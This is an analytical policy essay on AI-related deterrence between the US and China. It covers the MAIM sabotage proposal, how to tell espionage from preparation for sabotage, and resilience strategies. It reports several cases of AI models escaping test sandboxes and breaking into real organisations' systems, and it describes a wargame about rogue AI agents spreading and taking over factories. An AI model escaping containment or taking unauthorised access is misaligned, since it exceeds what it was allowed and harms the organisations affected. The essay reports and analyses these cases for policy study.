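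Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar argument. They would limit threats to especially risky methods, so that the leader could continue with safer ones. They also think MAIM could be useful even if the leader refused, because the leader would use up resources protecting its project, and other states would learn from its refusal that it was making a bid for dominance.

This is probably their best reply, but it works less well as the stakes rise. If a superintelligence were worth 20 in the same example, carrying on would be worth 4.9 and the leader would accept the risk. MIRI doubts that merely delaying a project would deter a government that expected to win world dominance. A refusal also doesn't clearly show hostile intentions, since the leader might simply fear that its rival would build a superintelligence first.

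### Failed and misattributed sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney question whether sabotage would stop a determined state, since a developer could rebuild or move its work. According to Mazarr, Rehman and colleagues went further and argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI is still easy to disrupt. It needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in datacentres too large and hot to put underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The disagreement is partly about what sabotage is meant to achieve, because an attack could seriously delay a project without ending it. In exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't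 stop them. MIRI admits that the sample is limited, but the result resembles the modest delays that covert sabotage has caused elsewhere.

The threat of retaliation might also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat to show that vague red lines work. If it has helped protect the American power grid, it should help protect American datacentres too. Hendrycks and Khoja do not resolve this difficulty, which is greatest for attacks large enough to matter.

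Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's hackers or carry out an attack that nobody could trace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back regardless of who would carry it out. That is correct insofar as the prospect of losing the project is what deters the developer.

Attribution still matters for escalation and communication. If Russia sabotaged an American project and Washington blamed China, the United States might retaliate against the wrong country. Early sabotage can also warn a rival only if the rival knows that it was sabotage, who did it, and why. A state that keeps its role secret to avoid retaliation gives up much of the ladder's value as a warning.

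### Whether mutual sabotage is worth wanting

Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Their argument is strongest if the target really is making such a bid. It does little to justify sabotage when a rival has mistaken a company's ordinary commercial project for one.

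They also present MAIM as a route to cooperation. A mutual slowdown would need enforcement, which states could provide if they were already able to disrupt each other's projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, unlike a race, which speeds both up. But the threat of disruption could also start a war in some crises, even if it enforces an agreement in others.

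Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a long joint slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not stop. How they compare depends on how likely each path is to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It also depends on how much someone values a future shared with China compared with one the United States dominates.

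With invented numbers, an American might value a future shared with other powers at 80, one dominated by the United States at 100, and either failed alignment or nuclear war at zero. If the slowdown under MAIM had a 90 percent chance of solving alignment and a race had a 60 percent chance, the slowdown would be worth 72 and the race 60. MAIM would then be better if its chance of causing a nuclear war was below about one in six. But if the race had an 80 percent chance of solving alignment, it would be worth 80, and MAIM would be worse even without any risk of war. People who agree about how governments will behave can therefore still disagree about whether to encourage MAIM.

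### China's view and proposals from 2026

Chinese officials do not appear to have responded publicly to the MAIM proposal. According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking in China indicate that its experts do not think the country is approaching a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. That fits Beijing's emphasis on wide adoption of AI, and is a reason to lower the probability of Delaney's first premise for now. If that probability were 30 percent instead of 70, and the other estimates stayed the same, the product of all the estimates would fall to about 11 percent.

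American researchers have since proposed alternatives that rely on resilience. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while each continues its own progress and makes its AI industry harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the industry more resilient. Like MAIM, the strategy draws on the Cold War, but it relies on a state's ability to withstand an attack rather than its vulnerability to one.

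The promises Mazarr proposes would face the commitment problem. Mazarr accepts that they would not be enough alone and gives resilience the central role. Resilience would reassure a state that feared attack, but not a lagging state that feared domination and had just lost its best means of preventing domination.

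## How the leading state can tell theft from preparation for attack

Espionage and covert sabotage, the first two steps on the MAIM ladder, often both begin with someone breaking into a network. If the leading state discovers the intruder before any harm is done, it has to judge whether the intruder came to steal information or to prepare an attack.

If engineers at an American AI company found a hidden program in the system that controls a datacentre's cooling, at least six explanations could fit.

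| Explanation | Why the program might be there |
|---|---|
| Spying | The cooling system had weak defences, and the intruder used it as a way to reach research files |
| Preparation for sabotage | A rival state wants to be able to shut the datacentre down later |
| A warning | A rival state wants the company to find the program and worry |
| Crime | A gang plans to demand a ransom |
| An accident | Software meant for another target spread further than its makers intended |
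| An AI system acting on its own | An AI agent broke in because that helped it finish some other task |

The purpose of an intrusion can also change. The hackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 may have begun by spying, according to Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020). Spies can also do damage by accident. Edward Snowden, who leaked many secret American documents, blamed a 2012 internet outage in Syria on a spying operation that went wrong. Buchanan told Defense One (2017) that he was not sure the details were true, but that the possibility of such accidents made any intrusion more threatening.

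### The cybersecurity dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself frighten other states into arming themselves. Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that hacking creates such a dilemma, because a state that breaks into a foreign network to spy or to defend itself looks as if it is preparing to attack.

A state can rarely do serious, well-aimed damage to a network without first studying it from inside, which may take months or years. A government that only wants the option of sabotage in a future war therefore has to break in during peacetime. States also break in to defend themselves. The US National Security Agency (NSA) once got into computers that Chinese hackers were using, and learned who their past victims were and whom they planned to target next. A victim has reason to fear even a defensive intruder, because the same access would be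 enough to wipe files.

Chinese hackers might enter an American AI laboratory's network to find out whether the United States was preparing to sabotage China's datacentres. The Americans who discovered them would have good reason to suspect sabotage. If Washington then set up access to Chinese datacentres as a precaution, and Beijing found it, each government would have evidence that the other was preparing an attack, although neither had planned one.

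*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* describes how a discovery like this could turn a political crisis into a war. Defenders search their networks harder in a crisis, so they are more likely to find intruders who have been there for years. Leaders may have no time to get the intruders removed, and may decide how to respond without the specialists who regard such intrusions as routine. The intruder's government cannot easily reassure anyone, because it would lose its access by revealing where its hackers are, and others have little reason to believe a promise never to use that access for an attack.

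Officials have overestimated an intruder before. In 1998, three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor hacked into the American military's logistics and communications networks. This happened at a time of tension with Iraq, and the general in charge of information operations worried that such a breach could disrupt a deployment.

*Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018) reviews Buchanan's book on the dilemma, and one reviewer, Jon Lindsay, doubts that the dilemma is so dangerous. Governments have usually answered disruptive attacks and large spying campaigns with sanctions, restrained covert action, or nothing at all. Lindsay adds that a state has reason not to risk good access on sabotage, because a failed attempt exposes its methods and ends the spying too.

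Both points are reasons to start with a low estimate of the chance that an intruder plans sabotage. However, the second is weaker if the lagging state expects the leader's next model to decide the race. The record Lindsay cites also comes mostly from times without a military crisis. When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote in 2020, the United States and China had not had one since both developed their hacking forces in the mid-2000s.

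### How far one clue should move a belief

Before examining the evidence from the datacentre, officials put the probability of sabotage at 10 percent and theft at 90 percent. Investigators then find that the intruder has access to the cooling controls, which they would expect in 60 percent of intrusions that prepare for sabotage but only 10 percent of thefts.

Out of 100 such intrusions, 10 would be preparation for sabotage and 90 would be theft. Six of the 10 and nine of the 90 would include access to the cooling controls. The intrusion at the datacentre is one of these 15, so the probability that it is preparation for sabotage is 6/15, or 40 percent. That is four times the original 10 percent, but theft is still more likely.

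Officials who start from a different belief reach a different answer from the same clue:

| Probability of sabotage before the clue | Probability after it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 11% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 50% | 86% |

Two officials could reason correctly from the same forensic report and still disagree about whether an attack is coming, because they began with different estimates of how likely one was. Buchanan expects a government's judgement to depend on how much it trusts the intruding state, how important the network is, and how threatening it considers hacking in general. During a crisis over Taiwan, Washington might reasonably start by putting the chance of an attack at 30 percent instead of 10.

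The answer also depends on how often ordinary thieves reach the cooling controls. If 30 percent of them do, rather than 10 percent, because building systems have weak defences, the probability of sabotage rises only to 18 percent. Leaving out crime, accidents and AI agents can also mislead officials. If officials give these explanations a combined probability of 10 percent, 80 percent is left for theft. If 40 percent of these other intrusions would reach the cooling controls, and 10 percent of thefts would, the probability of sabotage is 33 percent.

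### What a mistake costs

If a company thinks an intruder is stealing when the intruder is preparing sabotage, it might improve the protection of its model weights and neglect the cooling system. It might even leave the intruder in place for a while to learn what is being copied. If a government mistakes theft for preparation for an attack, it might retaliate against a state that had planned no attack, and so start the conflict it feared. That state would also have less reason to stop at theft in future if theft brings the same punishment as sabotage.

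How confident the leading state needs to be that an intruder is preparing sabotage depends on how it would respond. If sabotage would do 12 units of harm, and shutting the datacentre down for a thorough search would prevent it but do 1 unit of harm, the search is worthwhile whenever the probability of sabotage is above one in 12, or about 8 percent. In a crisis there might be no time to search, and the only way to prevent the sabotage might be to disable the intruder's own systems first. If doing that to a thief would start a conflict that did 60 units of harm, striking first would be worthwhile only if the probability of sabotage were above 83 percent. At 40 percent, the expected harm is 36 units from striking first and only 4.8 from waiting.

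Every starting belief in the table justifies the search, so officials who disagree about a rival's intentions may still agree on precautions. Only the highest belief justifies striking first, and even that result overstates the case for a strike, because the calculation assumes that striking would have no downside if sabotage really was coming.

### Clues to the intruder's purpose

The most useful clue is often which systems the intruder reached. Industrial controls usually hold few secrets worth stealing, so an intruder there is more likely to be preparing an attack. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by China, kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems. American agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt those systems in a crisis. CSIS's *Red Kraken* draws on that judgement.

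An intruder may reach a sensitive system while looking for something else. In July 2026 an intruder used up to eight AI agents against Taiwan's government over four days. The agents took more than 2,500 personnel records before turning to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies, according to Lee. The intruder could have been looking for more data to copy or for systems to sabotage. If the agents picked the new targets themselves, the choice may not reflect any official's intention.

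What the intruder copied is another clue. Investigators in the worked example might expect to find copied model weights in 70 percent of thefts but only 20 percent of preparations for sabotage. If they found that the intruder had copied the weights, the probability of sabotage would fall from 40 percent to 16 percent. This assumes that the two clues are independent given the intruder's purpose. Other files are less informative, since a thief and a saboteur would both want passwords and maps of the network. An intruder who has copied nothing might be a saboteur, or a thief waiting for the next model. The company's records of what left its network may also be incomplete.

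The timing of a break-in can also help show its purpose. An intruder who arrived just before a crisis may intend to influence it. Years-old access is harder to interpret, because a state preparing for a crisis and a spy who wants a steady supply of secrets both have to break in early. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* mentions small test attacks, and more traffic between the hidden program and its controllers, as possible signs that the intruder is preparing an attack. However, ordinary spying can also increase traffic, and an attack could come without either sign.

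A rival's government might send a message about the intrusion. If the message contains details that only the intruder could know, it is good evidence of who is responsible but weaker evidence of purpose, since a government could describe real preparation for an attack as a warning or a defensive measure. If the rival stays silent, the leading state learns very little, because thieves and saboteurs both prefer silence. Each government could ask the other for an explanation through the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026, but a guilty government could deny everything.

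### Knowing who did it and knowing why

Attribution establishes who carried out an intrusion, but not why. If investigators are 80 percent sure that an intruder works for China, and think there is a 40 percent chance that a Chinese intruder would be preparing sabotage, the probability that China is preparing sabotage is 32 percent. Even if they were certain that the intruder worked for China, the probability would rise only to 40 percent. To judge more confidently whether the intruder was preparing sabotage, they would need better evidence about intent.

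Nina Kollars, another of the reviewers in *Roundtable 10-6*, points out that it is often unclear whether a state ordered an attack, encouraged it or merely benefited from it. Skilled hackers can move between government work, private companies and their own projects. Joseph Nye's introduction mentions Chinese hackers who worked for the army during the day and for themselves in the evening. Kollars thinks this uncertainty may make governments less willing to escalate.

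A government that knows who attacked it may still struggle to work out the attacker's intentions. On July 21, 2026, CSIS, a research institute in Washington, ran an exercise with members of two House committees. They played the US government in an imagined crisis over Taiwan in 2027, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and past hacking operations played Beijing. The agent's first attacks disrupted West Coast ports for about three to five days. The players knew whom they were facing, but CSIS notes that leaders in such a crisis would have to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or beginning an attack. That could take up time they needed for mobilising.

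### RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents

Blaming the wrong attacker can be as dangerous as misjudging the real attacker's intentions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the president's top national security advisers. Of the 50 places across the four groups, 17 went to current or former US officials, some of them very senior, and 33 to analysts from RAND and other organisations.

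In the first of the game's two rounds, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. RAND asked the players whom they suspected, how the United States should respond and how it could prevent another attack. The second round was set a week later. The players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, with no known motive. The players then had to recommend what to do.

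Their preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and respond forcefully enough to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

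The players considered these responses incompatible. A government that mobilised against China in the first week would have antagonised the state whose help it needed in the second week. Uncertainty about further attacks also made players favour more aggressive responses, which suggests a government might act before it had a reliable answer.

They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure and military communications against attack, and isolating datacentres the attacker might have entered. They also wanted a faster way to trace AI agents to their owners, a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack, and a back channel to Beijing for dealing with rogue AI.

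Nobody played China, and Smith and colleagues do not report how many players favoured each response. The scenario was also much more violent than finding a hidden program in a cooling system. The game is therefore better evidence that blame affects the response than of what Washington would do about a silent intrusion.

### The breaches of US agencies

On December 4, 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials thought hackers linked to China had most likely broken into several government systems. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) lists three targets: an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse open-source intelligence, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and the Agriculture Department. Officials had become more confident about who was responsible, but by that evening no agency had publicly confirmed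 it. China's embassy said Beijing opposed using cybersecurity issues to smear China.

The purpose of the breaches was even less certain. It was unclear how serious they were, or whether the hackers had done more than look for easy ways in. The first two systems hold information that a spy would want, so espionage is a natural first guess. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had treated spying as normal, telling Fox News, "We spy on China; they spy on us."

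The hackers used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released that summer for cyber defence. Its use is weak evidence of who was behind the breaches, because copies circulate widely and Microsoft has found both state-sponsored and criminal groups using it. It may be slightly better evidence of purpose. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, explains in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) that such tools gain speed at the expense of stealth and depth.

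*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* suggests that the intruder behind a fast, noisy intrusion may have planned to use its access immediately and not bothered to hide, even though such an intrusion doesn't look like patient preparation for sabotage. This explanation becomes less likely the longer the access goes unused.

### AI models that entered real companies' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. According to CSIS, the models did this to achieve the test's objective. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Anthropic then looked through more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs.

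Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, one model got into a live database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

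Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, they were also running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released models have. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the British government's AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

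The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, about three months before the company knew about it. If one of the victims had been a Chinese AI laboratory, investigators in Beijing might have traced the intrusion to a leading American AI company and wrongly concluded that the United States was preparing an attack. If they had complained in May, Anthropic might have denied involvement in good faith.

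Accidents like these are a reason to give more weight to innocent explanations. They also create a new excuse, because a state caught preparing sabotage can falsely claim that an AI agent acted on its own. To check that claim, the victim would probably need the agent's instructions and records of its actions, which the other state may refuse to hand over.

### The November outages

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, technology outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures, the Associated Press reported, though so many in one week looked suspicious. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch software flaws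 that AI had found.

A search that finds no evidence of an attack does not rule one out, since a saboteur may try to make damage look like a fault. The better the search, the more reassuring this result is. If officials start with a 5 percent probability of an attack, and investigators would find traces of 80 percent of attacks, finding none lowers the probability to about 1 percent. If they would find traces of only 30 percent of attacks, the probability falls to about 3.6 percent.

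Hurried patching makes ordinary failures more common, so any one failure is weaker evidence of an attack. It also makes sabotage easier to hide, but only if the damage is small enough to look like an ordinary fault.

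## How the leading state can answer

A leading state usually has to choose how to protect its AI before it knows what a rival intends. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, groups the leader's options into three approaches. The leader can defend its AI well enough that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival so that it has less reason to attack.

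Each approach changes a different part of the rival's calculation. Suppose a lagging state values a successful attack at 10, because success would keep the leader from dominating it. The attack has a 50 percent chance of success and uses resources worth 1. The leader has a 40 percent chance of identifying the attacker, and would then retaliate, doing harm worth 5. The attack's expected value is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, so the lagging state goes ahead. The table shows the effect of different policies, and what happens if the leader has only a 5 percent chance of identifying the attacker.

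| Leader's policy | Value of attacking, 40% chance of identification | Value of attacking, 5% chance of identification |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 3.75 |
| Protection cuts the chance of success to 20% | −1 | 0.75 |
| Threats raise the harm from retaliation to 12 | −0.8 | 3.4 |
| Reassurance cuts the value of success to 5 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| Protection and reassurance together | −2 | −0.25 |

If the attacker has a 40 percent chance of being identified, any one of the approaches makes attacking worse for it than holding back. If identification is much less likely, tougher threats make little difference, and the leader needs both protection and reassurance.

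### Protection

Protection works whether or not the rival believes the leader. The protective measures Mueller describes include intercepting attacks, hiding or disguising important sites, making them harder to damage, keeping spare capacity (some of it in allied countries), and preparing to rebuild.

The leader pays most of the cost of security measures in advance, even if no attack ever comes. The measures can also slow research, and the more a government values reaching AGI first, the harder it will find that delay to accept. In the United States, private companies would bear much of the cost, and Mueller expects them to resist if they are not convinced that the measures are needed.

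Partial protection may achieve little. If a saboteur has five methods, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and the leader cuts the chance to 10 percent for four of them, the saboteur can use the fifth. Spare capacity avoids this problem because it limits the damage from all five. A developer that could move its work to another datacentre within two weeks would lose at most two weeks, whether the cause was a cyberattack, a bomb or an ordinary fire. RAND argued in July 2026 that resilience could even be a competitive advantage if damaging AI incidents become more common.

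Mueller also counts attacks on the rival's means of attack as a form of protection. A leader might, for instance, disable the computers that a rival's hackers were using. Doing so would risk starting the conflict the leader wanted to prevent, and would give the rival good evidence that the leader was dangerous.

### Threats of retaliation

Threats may be cheaper than trying to protect everything, because the United States already has powerful armed forces and a threat costs little if it works. But a threat works only if the rival believes it.

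Retaliation in kind, meaning damage to the attacker's own AI, may not be enough to deter an attack, even though it looks proportionate. Mueller compares the exchange to a chess player giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. The harm the leader can threaten this way is limited by how much the lagging state values its own AI industry. Suppose that industry is worth 5 units to the lagging state, and a successful attack on the leader is worth 10. With an 80 percent chance of success, the lagging state would expect to gain 8 from attacking, so it would go ahead even if it were certain to lose its whole AI industry.

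The leader could instead threaten something the rival values more, such as its trade, its power grid or its armed forces. Carrying out such a threat would hurt the leader too, so the rival may doubt that the leader would do it. Nuclear threats partly make up for this doubt because the possible loss is so large. A 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 is as bad as a certain loss of 10. Mueller thinks the American nuclear arsenal may do much to discourage large attacks on American infrastructure. But a rival that only wanted to spoil a training run might put the chance of a nuclear response at zero, in which case more destructive weapons would not help deter it.

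A government can make a threat more believable by publicly staking its reputation on carrying it out. It can also place datacentres near cities, where an attack would kill more people and so make escalation more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues advise building them away from cities, and residents might reasonably object to being put at risk to deter an attack. Exact red lines also have drawbacks, because a rival learns how far it can safely go, and the leading state loses credibility if the rival crosses the line and it does nothing, as American and Russian leaders have repeatedly done in the past decade.

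The most believable threats are those the leader would want to carry out anyway. Cutting off a thief's chip supply, for example, hurts the thief and protects the leader's advantage. But the leader can only withdraw what it still provides. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A threat to stop those sales would probably not frighten Beijing much. A threat also doesn't deter a state that expects the same punishment whether it attacks or not.

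### Reassurance

The leading state can reassure the lagging state, which has less to gain by attacking if it expects to remain safe. Mueller suggests options including joint projects between American and Chinese companies and letting Beijing see enough of American AI to allay its suspicions. A project that the United States ran with its allies might also reassure China, even if it excluded China, because Beijing might expect the allies to restrain Washington.

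A rival judges the leader mostly by its actions, and can nearly always find something that confirms its suspicions. In August 2026 CNAS recommended that Washington create diplomatic channels with China on AI. It also recommended an exercise on how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China got it first. CNAS does not speak for the US government, but a suspicious official in Beijing would probably pay more attention to the recommendations on intervention and theft than to the one on diplomacy.

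Rewards are another form of reassurance, and Mueller thinks they work best if they continue only as long as the rival behaves well. A rival could take a large single payment and attack anyway, but one that received a smaller benefit every month would lose future benefits if it attacked.

These approaches can conflict. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also make it better at attacking. Forces that make retaliation believable could also carry out a first strike, so they may frighten the state that the leader wants to deter.

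### The dispute over hardening

Hardening an AI project means making it difficult to steal from, sabotage or destroy. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They think a country such as Russia, whose own AI is weak, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They also think hardening would confirm hostile intent if the state doing it refused demands for transparency and negotiation.

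Delaney sets out what each side might recommend. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might advise companies to stop short of level 5, the highest security level for model weights. Rivals could then see more of what the companies were doing and rely on cyberattacks instead of missiles. Someone who prefers the race might advise the United States to harden its datacentres early and spread training across many sites.

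One objection to limiting security is that a company open to China cannot control who else gets in. Criminals could steal a model and sell it, or a third state could copy it and protect the copy badly. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, worries less about a great power with AGI than about individuals and small groups who might use it to make biological weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from such groups, so they need security that stops criminals but leaves other great powers confident that they could interfere.

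That combination is possible in theory. A company at level 3 could probably stop criminal syndicates but not the most capable states, and a datacentre with well-protected weights would still have power lines that a missile could hit. But the combination would be hard to maintain, because AI is making ordinary hackers more capable, and a weakness that lets in Chinese spies may also let in Russian or North Korean ones.

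The choice depends largely on how much hardening would raise the risk of open attack. Take a leader with weak security that faces the following risks in a year:

| Event | Chance with weak security | Chance with strong security | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 5% | 5 |
| Theft by criminals or a third state | 10% | 1% | 20 |
| Open attack | 1% | Unknown | 100 |

With weak security, the expected harm is 4.5. Strong security is better unless it raises the chance of an open attack above about 4 percent. An analyst who left out criminals and third states would put that limit at about 2 percent, and so reject some worthwhile hardening.

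The leading American companies are still around security level 3, so moderate improvements would still leave China with options other than missiles. The warning from Hendrycks and Khoja would matter more if a developer suddenly moved its work underground just as it began to automate its research. Gradual hardening that the government explained in advance should cause less alarm, especially since most protective measures add little to the leader's ability to attack.

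### Rideout and mutual restraint

The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published through RAND in April 2026, relies mainly on protection. It responds to the danger of an all-out race in which governments expect the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the military systems that rivals build with AI. The strategy's priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

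Under MAIM, a state must recognise that a rival is nearing superintelligence and be able to stop it. Rideout requires neither, because the state prepares to withstand what the rival does. Those preparations would also help the United States if China took the lead.

An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), objects that Rideout might fail if AI began to improve itself rapidly, because countermeasures could come too late and riding out the transition would only postpone the loss of power. The review also argues that it is contradictory to doubt that anyone can detect a rival's approach to AGI while proposing an intelligence centre to watch for dangerous military uses of AI. This objection seems weaker, because an army usually has to build and test a new weapon, which gives spies more to find than a change in software does. The more serious objection, about speed, depends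 on whether states could keep finding countermeasures in time, which Fearon and the defenders of MAIM disagree about.

Mazarr makes a related proposal called Resilient Equilibrium. It includes resilience and mutual promises not to attack AI projects. Washington would also hold back in using new AI-based powers, so that others did not expect it to subjugate them. The two countries could cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr also calls for better intelligence on rivals' AI and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

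Under MAIM, a state holds back from pursuing superintelligence because a rival could wreck its project. Mazarr instead proposes deterring attacks by making the target resilient enough to survive and retaliate. This resilience would cover far more than datacentres, extending to power and water systems, disaster recovery, and plans for keeping essential services running at reduced capacity. That makes the proposal expensive, but much of the spending would also help against criminals, terrorists and accidents.

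Neither Rideout nor Resilient Equilibrium would stop a state from building superintelligence. That is an advantage if the greatest danger is a war over a false alarm, but a drawback if it is a developer losing control of its AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues also want to prevent by threatening sabotage. Mazarr's proposal includes work on alignment and control, but it would not make a reckless developer wait for the results. If the United States invests to keep up, its margin of safety may also look to China like evidence that China is losing.

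### Whether a leader could promise not to exploit its lead

Any such promise faces the commitment problem, because the leader could break it after becoming stronger. To be believable, the promise would need some support that stays in place after power has shifted.

Delaney suggests building the promise into the AI. The United States could write a rule against helping it overthrow foreign governments into its models' specifications, the documents that set out how they should behave. The models would also have to block attempts to create a new AI without this rule. If that worked, none of the country's best AI systems would help a later president break the promise.

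Chinese experts would have to check that the models in use followed the rule and that no secret model existed without it. Ruling out a secret model would be harder, since one unrestricted copy could defeat the rule's purpose. The rule also requires an AI that can resist its own developers, which would be a safety problem if they needed to correct a mistake. Delaney doubts that Washington would restrict itself this much.

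Shared access might be simpler, but the kinds of sharing that are safest for the leader reassure its rival least. If China could always use AI nearly as good as America's, it would have less reason to fear domination. Access over the internet would not reassure China much, because America could cut it off when it decided to exploit its lead. Handing over the model weights would be more convincing, since America could not take them back, although China would also need enough chips to run them. America would then have lost much of its influence, and would depend on China to keep the weights away from criminals.

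Inspections could make several kinds of promise more credible, but AI is unusually hard to inspect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look nearly the same, and AI is built into large parts of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors with enough access to tell them apart would also learn commercial and military secrets. Nuclear inspections are easier to accept because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

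Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members could require separate hardware, isolated networks or special safety measures for AI in weapons. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to profitable markets. Rockets are a partial precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept many of their missiles in hardened underground silos, while space launchers stayed above ground, which made the two easier to tell apart.

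But the cartel would address a different fear from the one that drives MAIM. A lagging state worried about superintelligence also fears civilian laboratories, because automated research there could later lead to new weapons. To address this fear, inspectors need to know how much computing power a laboratory has and how it uses it. Hendrycks and Khoja point to methods for verifying the location of chips, and to datacentre inspections that AI could assist. Chip locations would be easier to share than source code, but inspectors could not tell from them whether the chips were automating research or serving customers.

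Joint limits on automated research would address the source of the fear most directly, because they would slow the shift in power instead of requiring the rival to trust the leader after it. The limits would be believable only if inspections were frequent enough to catch a violation before it gave the cheater a useful lead. If cheating made research five times faster, a state that cheated for one month would gain four months on a rival that obeyed the limits, and one that cheated for six months would gain two years. Each government would also want to be able to resume its own research quickly in case the other broke the agreement.

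Of these options, joint limits with inspection seem the most promising, mainly because they do not depend on what a dominant state would choose to do. They still need technical methods that nobody has used on this scale, and two governments willing to accept slower progress.

### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

The two governments have started with much smaller steps. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first round of AI talks in September, as part of trade negotiations. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on further talks and the channel for AI incidents.

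In November, Bessent said the governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent told reporters they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

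The incident channel could help after an accident like those in which American AI models broke into real organisations' systems, but it would do little in a crisis if nobody had the authority to act on an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that official statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments had not made these details public by mid-November.

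The agreement on military decisions addresses a different danger, that of an AI system starting or escalating a fight by itself. It would not prevent a state from using superintelligence to dominate others, since human officials could approve every step. It also does not limit how capable the systems become. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

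An offer to talk can also look like weakness. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage. Such comments may have been meant mainly for readers at home, but a government that believed them might wait for better terms.

### Measures against distillation

Washington combined the talks with measures against distillation and the renting of advanced chips abroad. Asia Times reported that intellectual property protection was also due to be a leading topic at the September summit.

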